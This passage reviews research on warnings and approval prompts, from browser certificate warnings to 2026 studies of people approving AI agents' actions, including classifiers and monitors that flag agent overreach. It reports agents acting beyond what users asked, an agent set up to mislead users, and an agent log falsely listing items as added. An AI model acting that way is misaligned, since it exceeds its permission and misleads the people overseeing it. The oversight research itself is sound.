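A reviewer can't use the line "report.csv contains 412 individual invoice rows" without the instruction about summary totals, which may be far back in the conversation. Under the proximity compatibility principle, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed in the 1980s, designers should display information close together when people have to combine it, and apart when people have to read one item and ignore the rest. "Close" can mean a similar colour or a shared shape as well as a short distance. In a cockpit, a single moving horizon line shows both pitch and bank, because pilots have to combine the two to make a level turn.

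Placing items close together on a display can also do harm. Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, describe an experiment in which people moved a lever left or right according to a letter in the centre of a display. People responded faster when neighbouring letters called for the same movement and slower when those letters called for the opposite movement. Both effects were stronger when the neighbouring letters were closer to the central one.

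Andre and Wickens then ran three experiments with flight readings. Participants either combined several readings to predict how likely the aircraft was to stall, or recalled the value of one. Colour worked as the principle predicts, but distance didn't. Performance in both tasks depended most on how close the relevant readings were to irrelevant ones. On an approval screen, quoting the user's instruction beside the file's contents may therefore help little if both are close to the file size, the time and the name of the email tool.

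Browsers offer a larger but less controlled comparison. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Many were certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the right website. The cause may be an attacker on the network or just a badly configured server. Chrome named the specific fault in the main text of the warning. Firefox showed it only behind a "Technical Details" link and in a second window that opened after the user chose to continue.

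In Chrome, people continued past 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer and 57% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox's second window, between 80% and 88% of people confirmed, whatever the certificate error. Nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details", and Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of warnings.

The two browsers' figures aren't quite comparable, because Firefox's second window reached only people who already wanted to continue. The visible detail seems to have changed what people did, but it's unclear that Chrome's users decided better. They most often dismissed the fault that Chrome ranked as the most serious, perhaps because it was also the most common.

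### Warnings that interrupt

A passive warning lets the person continue the task, while an active one stops it until the person responds. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared the two in a laboratory. Sixty people bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email and found fake messages about the orders. Nearly all clicked a link in at least one message. The links led to imitation login pages, where most participants saw a browser warning.

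| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake page | Read a whole warning | Understood its meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Active, Firefox | 20 | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| Active, Internet Explorer | 20 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Passive, Internet Explorer | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 10 | 9 | – | – |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who was typing by then dismissed it without meaning to. Six of the ten people missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login form.

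The passive box also offered no choices and recommended nothing, so interruption was not the only difference between it and the active warnings. The researchers assigned people to groups based on the browser they already used, not at random. The gap between Firefox's and Internet Explorer's active warnings was as large as the gap between Internet Explorer's active and passive ones. Half the people who got Internet Explorer's active warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth for Firefox's. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate problems, and several people said they always ignored that page.

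People could obey the warning without understanding it. Two people closed the warning, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before deciding that the website was broken. They stayed safe without learning anything about the email. Of the people who obeyed a warning and left, 32% believed that their real orders would be cancelled. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses to send report.csv but doesn't understand why it shouldn't be sent could easily approve the same rows in a file with another name.

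An approval request is active because the agent waits for an answer. But the request's line about the invoice rows can still be passive if the reviewer can press "approve" without looking at it. Egelman and colleagues' passive box failed in much the same way, while people gave their full attention to the form beside it.

### More obedience, little more understanding

People often heed active warnings in ordinary use. Akhawe and Felt reported that users continued past 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome, compared with 33% and 70% of certificate warnings, respectively. Malware warnings were almost always right, while many certificate warnings came from harmless server faults, so good judgement may explain some of the difference between the two types.

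The 37-point gap between the browsers on certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but the extra clicks may not explain the gap, because people ignored Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's one. Firefox also remembered sites that a user had accepted and did not warn about them again. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and continued to another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

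A randomised experiment avoids these problems. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) showed different certificate warnings to users of pre-release versions of Chrome for a month. The new text was shorter and less technical. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing until users clicked "Advanced". Adherence is the share of warnings after which people did not continue.

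| Text | Design | Warnings | Adherence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text added about one percentage point to adherence, and the new design added 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Novelty therefore doesn't explain the effect, though most users saw at most one such warning a month.

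The new warning text barely improved comprehension. In separate surveys, Felt and colleagues showed people the text of the warnings in a neutral layout and asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 38% with the old text, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements when asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the error on Bank of America's site. Most chose everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

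A blue button looks the same whether the connection is under attack or the server is badly configured. Like the red banner on every request, it most likely shifts bias, so people turn back more often in both cases. If 100 of every 10,000 certificate warnings signaled a real attack and the new design affected all of them equally, it would keep 26 more people from a dangerous connection and about 2,600 more from a harmless one. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms in their data, so the true figures are unknown.

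That tradeoff may be right for a browser, where turning back from a website usually does little harm. On an approval screen, a bright "refuse" button and a hidden "approve" link would stop more bad requests, but also a good deal of legitimate work. These measurements are also more than a decade old, and both browsers' current warnings may produce different rates.

### Making people attend to the key field

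Another approach leaves the choice unchanged but makes it hard to approve without looking at the fact. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this on people they had hired online to review three games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, asked for permission to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. The request named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the rest. In all, 2,277 people reached this decision.

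Some dialogs only emphasised the name. Others disabled the install option until people had waited, swiped the mouse across the name or typed it out. These obstacles appeared only when someone moved the mouse to the install option, so refusing was always quick.

| Display of the publisher's name | Installed the fake | Installed the fake and couldn't identify the name | Installed the genuine software | Sensitivity (d′) |
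|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 61% | 51% | 63% | 0.06 |
| Pop-up asking people to look at it | 55% | 46% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Yellow letters on black | 39% | 32% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 15% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Moving highlight, then a swipe across the name | 32% | 21% | 67% | 0.93 |
| Typing the name | 32% | 8% | 60% | 0.70 |

The last column gives d′, calculated from the researchers' counts with the earlier formula. With the plain dialog, people installed the fake almost as often as the genuine software, so the name made little difference. The five-second wait halved installations of the fake and reduced those of the genuine software by only four percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Unlike Chrome's blue button, the wait made people better at telling the two apart. Each d′ could be off by about 0.35 in either direction, which is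 too much to rank the best designs.

Requiring people to type the name nearly eliminated installations by those who had missed the clue, but the overall rate of bad installations was no lower than with the five-second wait. Of the 31 people who typed out the fake name and installed the software, 23 could identify the name afterwards, so they had seen the clue and installed the software anyway. In the researchers' pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

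Typing was also the slowest design for people installing the genuine software, followed by swiping. A fixed five-second wait would add 83 minutes if it applied to all 1,000 of an agent's requests, or about five minutes if it applied only to the 59 that the recorder flagged. But limiting the wait to flagged requests would not help with the one bad request that the recorder missed.

The second experiment had less encouraging results. A game requested "upgraded permissions", either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

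| Display of the permission | Granted access to all files | Granted the cookie | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 51% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 27% | 36% | 0.26 |
| Moving highlight and a ten-second wait | 19% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Typing the permission | 7% | 23% | 0.74 |

Here the waits made people less likely to grant any permission. The ten-second wait cut dangerous grants by 32 percentage points and harmless ones by 34, so people were no better at telling the two apart. The drop in dangerous grants would be misleading on its own. The groups with waits or typing had fewer than 40 people each. The only statistically significant improvement over the plain dialog was for typing, in an analysis that excluded people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission.

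The difference may be because people already know what Microsoft is. Looking closely at the genuine publisher's name reassures them, but doing the same with "Storage: website cookie" may not. If so, forcing reviewers to read the line about invoice rows would help those who remember the instruction about totals, but might only make others nervous about the word "raw".

Participants in both experiments saw the dialog once. In the third experiment, mentioned earlier, they dismissed a dialog repeatedly for five minutes before a field in it changed to tell them to choose "no" instead of "yes". Only 14% of people noticed the change immediately in a plain dialog. The proportion was 15% with yellow letters on black, which had worked well on first sight, 59% with the moving highlight and wait, 58% with the swipe and 73% with typing. Required responses therefore still worked after the kind of repetition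 that had made the bright colours useless.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues call the experiment artificial in their follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?*, and results from five minutes of clicking may not hold over a year of approvals. Reviewers who type the auditor's address forty times a week may come to do it without thinking. The required response probably has to include something that changes between requests, such as the number of invoice rows, rather than a fixed phrase like "I have checked this".

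### When the person can't continue

A hard stop prevents the user from continuing. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to a nearly unavoidable alert or to a control group. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

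The alert changed prescribing far more than those in Ancker and colleagues' clinics, where doctors accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. Clinicians did not place the order again within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% of comparable cases in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

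There were 194 alerts, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 orders that would otherwise have gone ahead, and it delayed treatment in about one case in 50. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how many bleeds those 85 orders would have caused, which a trial of this size could not measure. The delays were visible within days and each involved an identifiable patient, but nobody can identify the patients who were spared a bleed. An organisation that blocks agents' requests will likewise find the delays it causes easier to see than the harm it prevents.

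The approval rates defined earlier would also not reflect this harm, because a legitimate request counts as approved even if the approval comes too late to be useful. A hard stop therefore needs a quick way round it for people who have information that the system lacks.

### Before, with or after the reviewer's own judgement

Firefox showed the details of a certificate fault in a second window, after people had already clicked twice to continue, and 85% went on to confirm. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when the warning appears and that later clicks or information rarely change it. A final "Are you sure?" box with the line about invoice rows would appear just as late.

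People may decide very quickly on the first screen. In Chrome, 47% of those who continued past a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' obstacles also appeared late, when the mouse had already reached the install option, yet they reduced installations of the fake software. The obstacles appeared before the click instead of after it, and they made people spend time on the name. Those differences may matter more than the order of events alone.

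*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that tested three forms of "cognitive forcing". Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to request it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

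In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks like the bias shift in the permission experiment, where people resisted more but not more selectively. The study was small, but the participants were professionals doing their own kind of work.

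In both experiments, people received a machine's advice late. On an approval screen, the equivalent of that advice is the agent's proposal and its explanation. A reviewer has to see the proposal to form a view of it, but could do so before reading the explanation. The results are therefore a reason to show the independent fact before the agent's explanation, but not a reason to delay the fact. A screen could first show the recipient, the 412 rows and the user's instruction, and add the agent's account of what it was doing only when the reviewer asks for it.

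The timing of a warning may matter too. Pindrop, a voice-security company, reports a talk in which Vance described working with Chrome's engineers to show warnings at quieter moments, such as after a video has finished. People were significantly less likely to ignore warnings shown then. Pindrop gives no figures, but the finding fits the evidence that people check less when they have other tasks. An agent that can wait could hold its requests until a break in the reviewer's work, though it would finish later.

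| Condition | Effect on bad requests | Effect on good requests | Time cost | Setting and quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault named in the main text, not behind a link | Unknown; continuing varied by 24 points between types of fault, against 8 | Unknown | Not measured | Millions of real browser warnings; observational, with different users and designs |
| Active warning instead of a passive one | 45% deceived instead of 90% (Internet Explorer) | Not tested | Not measured | Laboratory, 30 people; not randomised, and the warnings differed in other ways |
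| Prominent safe button, hidden link to continue | Adherence up 26 points over all warnings, good and bad together | Included in the same figure | One extra click | Large randomised field experiment; strong on adherence, silent on accuracy |
| Highlight and five-second wait | Approvals down 30 points for software, 24 for permissions | Down 4 and 21 points | At least 5 seconds | Two randomised online experiments with deception; good for software, weak for permissions |
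| Typing out the key field | Approvals down 29 points for software, 43 for permissions | Down 4 and 34 points | Slowest design tested | The same two experiments |
| Required response after many repetitions | 43% to 73% noticed a vital change at once, against 14% | Not tested | Varied by design | Randomised but artificial; five minutes of repetition |
| Nearly hard stop | Dangerous orders abandoned in 57% of cases, against 14% | Treatment delayed for four patients | Long enough to end the trial | Randomised trial in hospitals; strong, but for one pair of drugs |
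| Own judgement before the AI's advice | Less agreement with wrong advice | Less agreement with right advice in one study | An extra answer for each case | One online experiment and one small study of professionals; neither tested independent facts |

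## Experiments on approval requests from AI agents

The people in those experiments were responding to prompts from browsers, installers and prescribing systems. In several studies from 2026, people instead reviewed the work of AI agents. In one of these studies, some reviewers saw a line very like the one about the invoice rows. The other studies show how people decide without such a line, or with a different kind of warning.

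### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks permission before running commands on a user's computer. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The experiment changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage.

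Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start. Someone who has answered 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

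Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved harmless commands, so their sensitivity is unknown. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their bias (c) about 1.5, meaning they could tell the dangerous command from harmless ones to some extent but leaned very strongly towards approval. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would refuse about 65% of dangerous commands, but also about 35% of harmless ones.

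Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% deserved it. The same users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a task, which is a better clue, since they evidently do engage with some of the agent's requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

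Anthropic published these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones) decides on most commands in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison is incomplete.

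Adding the testers as a second check on auto mode would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because they refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain the gap.

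Every tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only the command, without any annotation. The experiment therefore shows how poorly people can do without extra information, but not whether showing a fact beside the command would have helped them.

### What programmers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle approval requests from AI agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

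These are self-reports from volunteers recruited partly through the researchers' professional contacts. The volunteers sound more careful than Anthropic's testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Even someone who reads most requests carefully can miss a bad one at the end of a long day.

Whether people catch a bad request depends on what they check as well as how carefully they check it. In the survey, 32% said they check the file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. Neither check would reveal anything wrong with sending report.csv to the auditor. 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The invoice request would probably get none of this extra care, since the user had asked the agent to send the auditor a report.

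Users can't judge some requests from the prompt alone, however carefully they read it. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files. Some reports fall into both groups.

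### Deciding in advance

If frequent prompts wear people down, users could make some decisions in advance. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals for permission systems that adapt to individual users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested one approach by comparing users' own rules with approving every action.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered a prompt for every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing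 information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules removed 40% of the prompts, but after adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

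Overly permissive rules caused few of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they were prompted to decide, and they approved 133 of the 148 actions.

The approval rates in the last row aren't fully comparable, because people with rules saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask". Someone who would refuse everything private could choose "never" and would not be counted. This can't explain the whole difference. Even if people with rules would have refused every action that a rule settled, they would have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, compared with 40% for people asked about every action.

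Yan couldn't determine why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. Yan later added some people to the rules group without random assignment, but the gap in approvals was no smaller in the original randomised sample.

Overreach in this experiment was often mild. Everyone in the rules group who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and some may have been glad of the call. But 17 of the 23 who got a prompt about reading private messages also approved it.

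In the second group, when people had to review every action, 7 of their 18 prompts were for overreach. When the model reviewed actions first, 7 of 10 were. A prompt had therefore become much stronger evidence that something was wrong, yet people refused overreach no more often. They may not have realised that a prompt now meant the model had declined to clear the action. A filter that only changes which requests reach reviewers doesn't warn them as an annotation does unless the screen explains why the request is there.

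### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether such information changes decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four designs. For the invoice request, the designs would work as follows:

1. The conventional prompt has a short description of the action.
2. The second design adds the exact arguments, meaning the actual file, recipient and other details that the agent has passed to the email tool.
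3. The third adds the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent did, in time order. One of the log's entries records that the agent selected raw invoice rows.
4. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but connects them. It quotes the instruction, and directly above the buttons it explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind this statement.

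Each volunteer did two practice trials and then made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about malicious ones. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, with 120 malicious and 120 legitimate requests for each design.

| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Comprehension | Median time |
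|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts in a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

(The values of d′ and c follow from the researchers' counts and the earlier formulas.)

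Between the first design and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones by six. People had become better at telling the two kinds apart, not just more willing to refuse. With the last design, they refused 17 of the 120 legitimate requests. If their sensitivity had stayed at 1.26, refusing as many unsafe requests would have meant refusing about 35 legitimate ones.

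The drop in unsafe approvals is too large to attribute to chance. The gain in sensitivity is less certain, because each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.4, and more after accounting for each reviewer making 12 decisions. Reviewers probably became both better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and more willing to refuse, but the experiment was too small to separate the two effects with confidence.

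The third design added both the user's instruction and the log, so it is also unclear which of them helped. The first two designs didn't display the instruction, and the volunteers, unlike real users, hadn't written it. Some of the drop from 43.3% to 32.5% may therefore have come from showing volunteers a rule that a real user would partly remember. Testing a design with the instruction but no log would show how much.

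### What the joined-up statement added

The comparison between the last two designs is the most informative because both contained the same facts. Reviewers approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement may prevent about a quarter of unsafe approvals, or none. The adjusted difference in legitimate approvals was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5.

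Twenty people per design were too few to settle this. Judging by the width of the interval, an experiment would need roughly 90 people per design to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. Hossain and colleagues also didn't preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them before collecting the data), and they describe the results as exploratory.

The clearest benefit of the statement was speed. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, though the interval for that difference almost reaches zero. They found the two designs about equally demanding. Decisions took at least twice as long with either design as with the conventional prompt. The difference between 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the statement adds up to almost five hours over 1,000 requests.

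The statement seemed to help most in long workflows, where a log is hardest to follow. In 12-step workflows, reviewers approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the statement and 20 with the log. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, such as an agent copying raw rows into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet into a draft and the draft into report.csv. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design.

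Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for such chains, and that a diagram or step-by-step account may work better. But the statement's rate of unsafe approvals on these requests, 7 in 30, was about the same as its overall rate. The log, by contrast, did unusually well on these requests compared with its overall rate of 32.5%. With so few cases, chance could easily have produced the tie between the two.

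Reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests even when the statement was directly above the buttons. They also got 18% of the comprehension questions wrong, so misunderstanding may account for many of these approvals. The rest may have come from people who didn't read the statement, or who read it and discounted it. Skitka's scenarios were meant to distinguish between these two cases. The published results don't link each person's answers to their decisions.

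### When most requests are legitimate

Half the requests in this experiment were malicious, which probably made the volunteers suspicious. With a conventional prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The two studies differed in many other ways, but dangerous requests are usually rare in practice, as they were in Anthropic's test.

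If only 10 in 1,000 requests were bad and reviewers approved good and bad requests at the same rates as in the experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement would stop about 3 more bad requests and block about 58 more good ones. Ignoring the extra time, the change would be worth making if a wrong approval did at least 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The figure of 58 is based on a difference of only seven good requests in the experiment, so it could be far too high or too low.

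A low base rate of harmful requests would also affect how reviewers behave. They might refuse fewer legitimate requests because they would have less reason for suspicion, but they might also stop reading. Nobody has yet tested the consequence statement over hundreds of mostly harmless requests.

The volunteers saw only correct statements. In practice, a monitor has to work out what the agent did, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. Because half the cases were violations, 96% of its alerts were correct. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were violations, the same detection and false alert rates would produce about 9 correct alerts and 41 false ones. Only 18% of the alerts would then be correct, close to the 15% for the hypothetical recorder used earlier to illustrate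 false warnings.

The monitor also did much worse with incomplete information. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records of the agent's actions, but only 51 when the records were incomplete. When it checked actions against a general list of sensitive actions instead of what the user had forbidden, it detected 30 of the 80, and its false alerts tripled.

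Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions. Across 120 malicious runs per agent, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Automatic blocking stopped a larger share of violations than reviewers did with the best display, although the two were measured in different tests. The researchers propose letting the monitor decide clear cases and sending people the ones it can't resolve, with a note of what evidence is missing. They haven't tested how well people decide those cases, which are likely to be harder than the ones in the experiment.

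### A notice, a reminder and an alert

The consequence statement describes what the agent is about to do. Other warnings only tell people to be careful or that something may be wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these other warnings in a study of 303 people recruited online. Each person did three tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing travel options. The researchers set up the agent to mislead the user in every task.

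| Warning | When it appeared | Noticed a problem |
|---|---|---:|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | As an icon and short text with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | After a suspicious output, stopping work until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% |

People counted as having "noticed" if they later answered "Yes" or "Unsure" when asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual. Someone could therefore accept the agent's work, feel doubtful when a researcher asked about it, and still count as having noticed. Far fewer people correctly identified the problem (2.7% of those with the static notice).

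The paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. The percentages fit the tables if Li and colleagues counted tasks instead of people, with three tasks each (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180). If so, the alert did better than the reminder by nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. The difference between the static notice and the other two is larger, but with such unequal groups it is unclear whether assignment was balanced and random, as the text describes.

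The agent was misleading in every task, so the study had no equivalent of the legitimate approval rate. The reminder beside each reply may have made people doubt all the replies more, including those that were fine. Every group saw a warning, so the effect of the static notice itself is unknown. Only 24% of the people shown that notice remembered seeing it.

The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the output. In a cover letter task, 6% of people who saw the static notice noticed a problem, compared with 40% of those who saw the alert. The shares were 10% and 50% in a web search task, but only 8% and 15% when people compared travel options. Each alert figure is probably based on about 20 people, but the pattern makes sense, because knowing when to look is of little use to someone who can't tell what to look for. The line about the invoice rows would give people something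 to check.

Warnings also reassured some people. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the problem often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. Some said the alerts made them feel safer because they took them as a sign that the system was monitoring for problems. This resembles reliance in Meyer's sense. A recorder that displays a warning on some requests may therefore make reviewers less careful with requests that have no warning, including the bad ones it misses. Li and colleagues measured reported trust, not later decisions, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

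People can also notice a problem without changing what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. After each exchange, a separate model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, checked for problems such as overconfidence or flattery. If it found any, a small label appeared below the reply, and users could click it to read an explanation and see the passage concerned.

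Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change visibly. The labels were deliberately easy to ignore, and most chatbot replies don't require a decision from the user. The same information might have more effect in an approval request, because the user has to make a decision.

### Faster checking and false confidence

Some designs help people examine an agent's work without making their judgements more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

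In the first experiment, participants often missed small errors. One participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed it, although the cart, also on the screen, contained only two. The cart was evidence independent of the agent's own account of what it had done.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that showed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people using this interface found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

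With only 12 participants, all three estimates are rough, and the task was to judge finished answers, not to approve actions. Hossain and colleagues found a more favourable result, with confidence matching accuracy somewhat better for the consequence statement than for the log. One possible reason is that the consequence statement directs attention to the result, and to whether the user had ruled it out, rather than to the agent's steps. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that each step succeeded.

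In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had thirty-six people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily caught the defects that made the checks fail, but they often overlooked the others while feeling highly confident.

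Some people who missed silent defects had run only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts in earlier interviews with 12 other people, some of whom kept approving actions and asking for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result worked.

A failed check is an independent fact because it comes from running the code, not from the agent's description of it. It is therefore encouraging for annotations that people easily caught visible failures, although a failed check is much harder to explain away than a line about where a file came from. A passed check is also an independent fact, but people can read too much into it, since it shows only that the code did what the check tested.

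The same mistake is possible on an approval screen that displays nothing when the recorder's history of a file is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues' monitor therefore has a separate verdict, "unknown", for incomplete records, and their design calls for showing these gaps to the reviewer. If the recorder had no record of what went into report.csv, the screen would have to show that instead of leaving the space blank.
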